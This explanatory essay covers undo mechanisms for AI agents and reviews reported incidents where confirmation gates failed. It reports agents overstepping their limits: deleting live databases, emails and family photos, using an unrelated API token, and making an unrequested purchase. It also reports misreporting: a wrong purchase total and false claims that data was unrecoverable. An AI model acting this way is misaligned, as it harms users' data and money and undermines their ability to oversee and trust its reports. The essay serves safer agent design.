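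Developers can make an agent's work easier to take back in several ways.

| Method | What happens | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes a message and leaves it for the user to send | When the user sends it |
| Delayed sending | The message waits for a set time, and the user can cancel it | When the message leaves |
| Recoverable deletion | Deleted items go to a trash folder | When the trash empties |
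| Snapshot | Software saves a copy before the agent makes a change | When the copy expires or somebody deletes it |
| Dry run | A command lists what it would change without changing it | When the real command runs |
| Isolated copy | The agent works on a copy, and the user decides what to bring back | When the user merges the result |

A dry run gives the user a better confirmation prompt, though it doesn't make the action reversible. If the agent works in an isolated copy, the user can review the finished work once instead of approving each step.

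With delayed sending, a message goes out if the user does nothing, whereas an unanswered confirmation prompt stops the action. The undo period therefore has to be long enough for the user to see the notice and cancel, which rules out the few seconds Gmail allows.

The higher the stakes, the more mistakes the user must catch during an undo period for it to be a better choice than a prompt. Suppose that 1% of actions are unwanted, undoing an action is free, a prompt costs 50 cents' worth of the user's time, and reading a line in a daily summary costs 5 cents' worth. If the action could lose $200 and the user would catch 60% of mistakes at a prompt, an undo period is cheaper as long as the user catches at least 37.5% of mistakes before it ends. For a $2,000 action, the user would have to catch about 58%, almost as many as at a prompt.

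### How well agents recover

An agent can restore a file on the user's computer from a saved copy, but it needs a compensating action, such as a cancellation, to reverse a hotel booking. Kang and colleagues describe two systems that plan for undoing actions. SagaLLM (2025) works out compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) saves checkpoints and gives a separate undo agent a list of what to reverse. Planarian combines local snapshots with compensating actions for remote changes. Compensation can also fail, for example if the hotel refuses to cancel.

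The agent's memory also has to match the restored state. If software restores a deleted file but the agent's history still lists it as deleted, the agent may create it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one.

Researchers have seldom measured whether such systems work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered dealt with rollback and that none measured recovery. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026) report that their system, which uses a log of the agent's actions, was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and token use than methods in which a language model handles the recovery. Several of the researchers work at the software company WSO2. The comparison does not measure how often the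 user gets the earlier state back.

*UndoBench* (2026) gives recovery rates for a common failure in which the agent changes something but never receives the confirmation. For example, the agent pays Hallam Print, the connection drops, and the agent has to find out whether the payment went through. If it tries again without checking, it may pay the supplier twice, for a total of £3,680. A Gemini model recovered in 21.08% of such cases and GLM-5.2 in 21.89%. These rates were 60 and 55 percentage points below the models' measured competence at the tasks.

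When requests could be repeated without further effect, both rates rose to about 33%. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement ran from nearly zero to 33 percentage points. *UndoBench* counts a recovery when the agent finishes the task without duplicating anything, so its rates don't show how often an agent can reverse an action the user didn't want. They do suggest that an agent that performs a task well can't be relied on to repair it.

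In small tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring files was more reliable as long as nobody else had edited them. Restoring a whole saved file worked in all four cases without later edits, but in all eight cases with later edits, it erased that work.

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how many prompts could be avoided by saving a private copy of a file before the agent added text to it. In their replay of 1,209 harmless sessions, this removed only one of 1,904 prompts. It removed another 14 from sessions that contained planted attacks, where the user would have had to notice the change afterwards. The sessions contained few such edits, so coding agents might benefit more, but a local copy cannot undo the bookings and messages that make up much of other agents' work.

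### The limits of undo

At an assumed storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a full copy of a two-terabyte database costs $40 a month, as much as 80 confirmation prompts at 50 cents each. A copy of a 200-megabyte mail folder costs less than half a cent a month. Saving only the differences between versions is cheaper but still keeps the old data, and a user who deletes messages for privacy may not want any copy kept.

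An agent with broad access can delete the backup along with the original, as happened at the software company PocketOS. The backup therefore needs a separate credential that the agent can't reach, as in the *Guarded Commits* design.

Undoing work can also cause harm. Mao and colleagues grouped their tasks by the kind of damage each accusation invited, and the tasks that invited a rollback had the highest average harm of the six groups. An agent that can easily restore an old version may do so because someone wrongly complained about the new one. The user should be able to easily undo the agent's work, but the agent may need permission to undo work that somebody has already checked.

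None of these methods can recall a message once somebody has read it.

### The inbox with fewer prompts

In the original example, a typical gate would have paused the agent for confirmation before a permanent deletion, the reply to Hallam Print and the payment. If the developer makes more of the steps reversible, they can remove most of those prompts.

| Step | What the developer changes | Does the agent still ask? |
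|---|---|---|
| Archive the newsletters | The agent saves a list of what it moved, so one command can restore them | No |
| Delete old messages | They stay in a trash folder for 13 months, and the agent can't empty it | No |
| Reply to Hallam Print | A routine reply waits two hours before it goes out, and a reply that makes a promise stays a draft | Only by leaving a draft |
| Pay Hallam Print £1,840 | The bank schedules the payment for the next morning | Yes |

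The 13-month recovery period is for a user who looks at the $3,000 contract about once a year. They would probably miss a 30-day limit, but would nearly always notice the deletion within 13 months. If that raises the chance of recovery to 99%, the stakes fall below the careful user's threshold. If the user wants the messages permanently deleted, the agent should do a dry run and ask once, showing the full list.

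Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy that is stricter about the reply. An agent may make restorable changes and then notify the user. It needs approval or an agreed budget for changes that a further action can make up for at a known cost. It must ask before every change that is hard to recover from, and may never make irreversible changes on its own. They count a deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible, so a person would have to authorise even "Thanks, we have received your invoice". The rule p × d × L > c usually wouldn't require that prompt, because so little is at stake.

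The payment still needs a prompt because £1,840 is a lot to risk on the user reading a summary before morning. The approval should name the amount, the account and the invoice, and it should lapse if the supplier sends a new invoice or the payment is delayed. If the user approves too quickly, they can still cancel until the bank sends the money the next morning.

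## Cases in which the gate failed

In the best-known cases of agents deleting data or spending money without permission, the user apparently never saw a confirmation prompt for the harmful action. The agent didn't recognise the action as serious, broke a rule it had been given, or lost the rule during the session, or no software enforced the rule, or the user had turned prompts off. Most of the cases below combine two or more of these failures.

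### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes how the agent ran into mismatched login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume, which held the live database. Crane says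 the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but it carried out deletion requests sent directly by a program at once. Crane believed the backups had gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

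When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to guess. It had broken that instruction, since it said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. It is less clear that the agent broke this one, because git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The instruction covers the deletion only if the model generalises from git commands to other destructive actions. A rule about effects, such as "never delete stored data unless I ask", would have covered it explicitly.

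Crane and Railway initially gave different accounts of the rest. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Question | Crane, the day after the deletion | Railway, three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Could Crane have used a weaker token? | No, every token had full powers | Yes, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway deleted them with the volume | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies elsewhere |
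| What did PocketOS get back? | A three-month-old copy | All its data |

Crane later said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in as soon as he found out and got the data restored within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Even though the data was restored, the deletion was not reversible in the sense used here, because the rental companies were harmed while they waited.

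The two accounts of the tokens can be reconciled because they concern different limits. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, so a token for the staging environment alone should have kept the agent away from the live database. Crane also wanted tokens limited by type of operation, so that one made for managing domains could not delete anything. Either limit would have stopped this deletion without anyone having to judge how serious it was.

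Railway's staff already knew that direct requests skipped the 48-hour delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help after losing a volume on 13 April. An employee replies that deletions by direct request are immediate and permanent, and that the delay applies only to deletions made through the website. Railway later said that it keeps copies elsewhere, so it may have been able to recover that customer's data too. If so, a customer's chance of undoing a deletion may have depended on who at Railway handled the request.

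According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, the company has since made volumes deleted by direct request recoverable for 48 hours too, and it also delays the deletion of their backups. This would have let Crane recover his data, since he noticed the loss within minutes. It might not help a company that loses a rarely used archive on a Friday evening and finds out on Monday.

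The change makes the mistake reversible but doesn't require the agent to ask. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. A prompt would probably have helped, because nobody had asked for anything to be deleted. But the agent's request identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", and a person who saw it might have made the same wrong assumption as the agent. Railway could have written a more useful prompt, because it could look up which service was using the volume.

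Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before it ran commands. If he had, either the prompt failed to appear or somebody approved the command. If he hadn't, this is also a case in which the user had switched prompts off. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

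### Eggs for $31

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to his account, which the NZ Herald republished, he logged Operator into his grocery services so that it could compare prices. This also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart, another delivery service. Fowler left his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

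OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase, but it bought a dozen eggs without asking. The eggs were $13.19, and delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, but Operator reported a total of $19.68. OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

The confirmation rule relied on the model to ask, and no other check stopped the order. Operator had sometimes failed to ask in OpenAI's own tests, so some failures were to be expected. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish whether the model failed to recognise the last click as a purchase or recognised it and went ahead without asking.

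A prompt would almost certainly have prevented the purchase, since Fowler had asked only for a search. An average error rate can also be misleading in a case like this. At the 1% rate assumed in the earlier example, even the careful user's agent would make a $31 purchase without asking, because the threshold is $56. But when the user has asked only for prices, almost any purchase is unwanted. If the chance that a purchase is unwanted is 90%, the threshold falls to about 62 cents.

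### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from ordinary-language requests. He had told the agent not to change anything without his approval. SFist (2025) quotes an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The project was also under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

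The agent later acknowledged the freeze instruction, so the instruction was probably still in its session. But no software seems to have enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing a planning-only mode, in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

A confirmation prompt would probably have helped here too, because Lemkin had explicitly asked to see every change. Separating the databases is a stronger protection, since it works even if the user approves a bad command.

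The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the restore function worked after all. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

### An instruction lost in a full inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. The agent ran on her own computer through OpenClaw, an open-source program. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails in bulk. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

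Yue thinks the instruction was lost during compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. If that version leaves out "don't act until I tell you to", the model continues without the restriction.

The agent's own account seems to conflict with Yue's explanation. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when she confronted the agent, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her complaint may have put the instruction back into the session, so this answer doesn't refute her explanation. The text that the model received just before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there.

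The workflow had succeeded for weeks on a test inbox that was apparently too small to fill the agent's context window. Good results in short sessions are therefore weak evidence that an agent will still follow an instruction in a long one.

A prompt from the harness would probably have stopped the deletions, because it wouldn't have depended on the model's memory. The prompt would have had to cover the whole batch at once to avoid approval fatigue. The agent also didn't need the ability to delete, since she wanted only suggestions.

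The lasting damage was probably small, since the Daily Star reports that the agent moved the emails to the trash and the archive, from which Yue could presumably restore them. The agent later wrote that this wouldn't happen again and that it had saved the approval requirement as a hard rule, but a saved rule is still text that the model has to receive and follow.

### A live database used as scratch space

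In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 reportedly wiped a database with a command normally used to compare things, whereas the harmful step in the cases above at least looked like a deletion or a purchase. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, based on the developer's Reddit post.

The developer was reworking a website and gave the agent direct access to the live database, allowing it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. One Prisma command compares two versions of that structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and started to rebuild it from outdated files.

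All 22 tables were affected, including those for users and reviews. Two disappeared because the outdated files did not include them. The agent soon noticed, stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The website was a personal project. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild parts of the site.

An ordinary prompt might not have helped. The command was "prisma migrate diff", and "diff" suggests a harmless comparison. The developer would have had to check a long database address near the end of the line. Software could make this check more reliably by comparing the address with that of the live database and refusing to run the command if they matched.

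Prisma says that since version 6.15 its tool has blocked the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a human consents. That protection may not cover a comparison command, which destroys data only if someone gives it the wrong address. The developer may also have been using an older version.

### Missing prompts and exceeded permissions

In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command:

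`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders. The last, "~/", stands for the user's entire home folder. In tamnd's thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter blames a setting that lets Claude Code run commands without asking. That is plausible, but the commenter was not the person who lost the files. The incident reports discussed earlier, where users had often set the agent to run without asking, are better evidence for this kind of failure.

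A prompt would have given the Mac's owner a chance to notice two extra characters at the end of the line. Many people would probably have missed them, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The warning "This will delete your entire home folder" would have been much harder to overlook.

Approval doesn't help if the agent then does something else. Docker, a software company, describes how the investor Nick Davidov let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, tidy his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Landymore reports that Davidov later said he had worked out how to recover them. Davidov had answered the permission prompt correctly, but nothing limited the deletion to the files he had approved. A second prompt might have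 helped if it had listed the photos.

A larger deletion is too poorly documented to establish which part of the gate failed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the report relies on a Reddit post that has since been deleted. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so a user who was watching could hardly have stopped it in time.

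### Comparing the failures

The table leaves out Davidov's photos and the 48,218 files. Its second column lists the most likely failures, but only the Operator case includes an admission by the company whose model failed to ask.

| Case | What failed | Would a prompt have helped? | What was still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent mistook live data for test data, and Railway didn't hold the deletion | Probably, if it identified the live database | A weekend of disrupted business |
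| Operator | The model didn't follow its confirmation rule | Almost certainly | $31.43, less the value of the eggs |
| Replit | The agent ignored an instruction that no software enforced | Probably | Mainly Lemkin's time |
| OpenClaw | The session probably lost the instruction | Probably, as one prompt for the whole batch | Probably little |
| Opus 5 | The agent didn't recognise a destructive use of an ordinary command | Only if it identified the live database | Some content and the time to rebuild it |
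| Claude Code on a Mac | The agent included the home folder by mistake, and prompts may have been off | Perhaps, if it named the home folder | Unclear |

In three of these cases, the user hadn't authorised any change. Fowler wanted a price, Yue wanted suggestions, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze. Requests like these don't require the power to buy, delete or overwrite, so the safest design is to withhold it from the agent. Withholding it is easier than estimating stakes because the developer only needs to know that the task requires no changes. This wouldn't have worked for the Opus 5 developer, who wanted the agent to fix the database, but he could have given the agent a copy to work on.

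The people involved were also often wrong about what they could recover. Crane thought he had recent backups, then thought he had lost them, and finally got everything back. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. If users don't know how bad a deletion is after it has happened, an agent is unlikely to estimate the loss accurately beforehand.

### What a confession is worth

Several of these agents wrote apologies that newspapers quoted as explanations. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given, and Replit's agent said it had panicked. These statements do not establish why the agents acted as they did.

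When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model writes an answer from the text of the session. The answer may correctly describe the commands the model ran and the rules it had, because both are in that text, but the internal computation that produced one command instead of another is not. Any reasoning the model wrote out at the time may also be incomplete. A person might explain such a mistake by saying "I panicked", and a model trained on human writing can produce the same phrase whether or not anything like panic occurred.

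The confessions also contain errors. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work", although Windows Central says the whole experiment lasted 12 days. The PocketOS agent described a git rule as if it clearly covered storage volumes.

In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, agents often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made. An angry user who demands an explanation puts similar pressure on an agent, so a confession is weak evidence that the agent was at fault and even weaker evidence of its motive.

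A confession can still be useful if it points to something people can check. Claude's explanation of the Mac deletion identified the two characters that caused it, which anyone can confirm by reading the command. The developer learned from the Opus 5 agent's admission that he needed to start a recovery. In both cases, the useful part was a fact about what had happened rather than the model's explanation of why it had done it.

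### Counting incidents

Most of these accounts started with one affected person. When Crane wrote his, he was in a dispute with his suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Railway's reply promotes its safety features, and Docker and Prisma describe failures that their products are meant to prevent. These interests make outside confirmation important, though they don't make the accounts false. The PocketOS deletion is the best supported because Crane and Railway agree on the main events despite their different interests. Only the developer has confirmed what happened in the Opus 5 case.

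Users can also blame the wrong program. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping out unsaved changes, then found that the cause was a testing tool they had written.

The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says that the OpenClaw agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says, in an AI-generated summary, that it deleted hundreds. Both rely on Yue's own posts, so neither is independent evidence of how many emails she lost.

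The security company Cyera has counted 188 incidents, but it sells data protection, so its figure is best treated as a vendor's collection. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are more independent, but they collect reported incidents of many kinds, and neither is a complete count of failed confirmation gates. The AI Incident Database also lists the PocketOS deletion, as Incident 1469.

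None of these collections can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents took similar actions without harm. The same 188 failures would mean a rate of about one in 530 if agents took 100,000 risky actions, and about one in 530,000 if they took 100 million.

The reported cases are also unlikely to be typical. The gate's successes mostly go unreported, because a user who refuses a dangerous command has no disaster to describe. Someone who approved a harmful command may be too embarrassed to report it, which would make failures of attention look rarer than they are. Sudden losses are also easier to notice. Crane knew within minutes that his database was gone, but a company whose agent sends a customer list to the wrong supplier may never find out.
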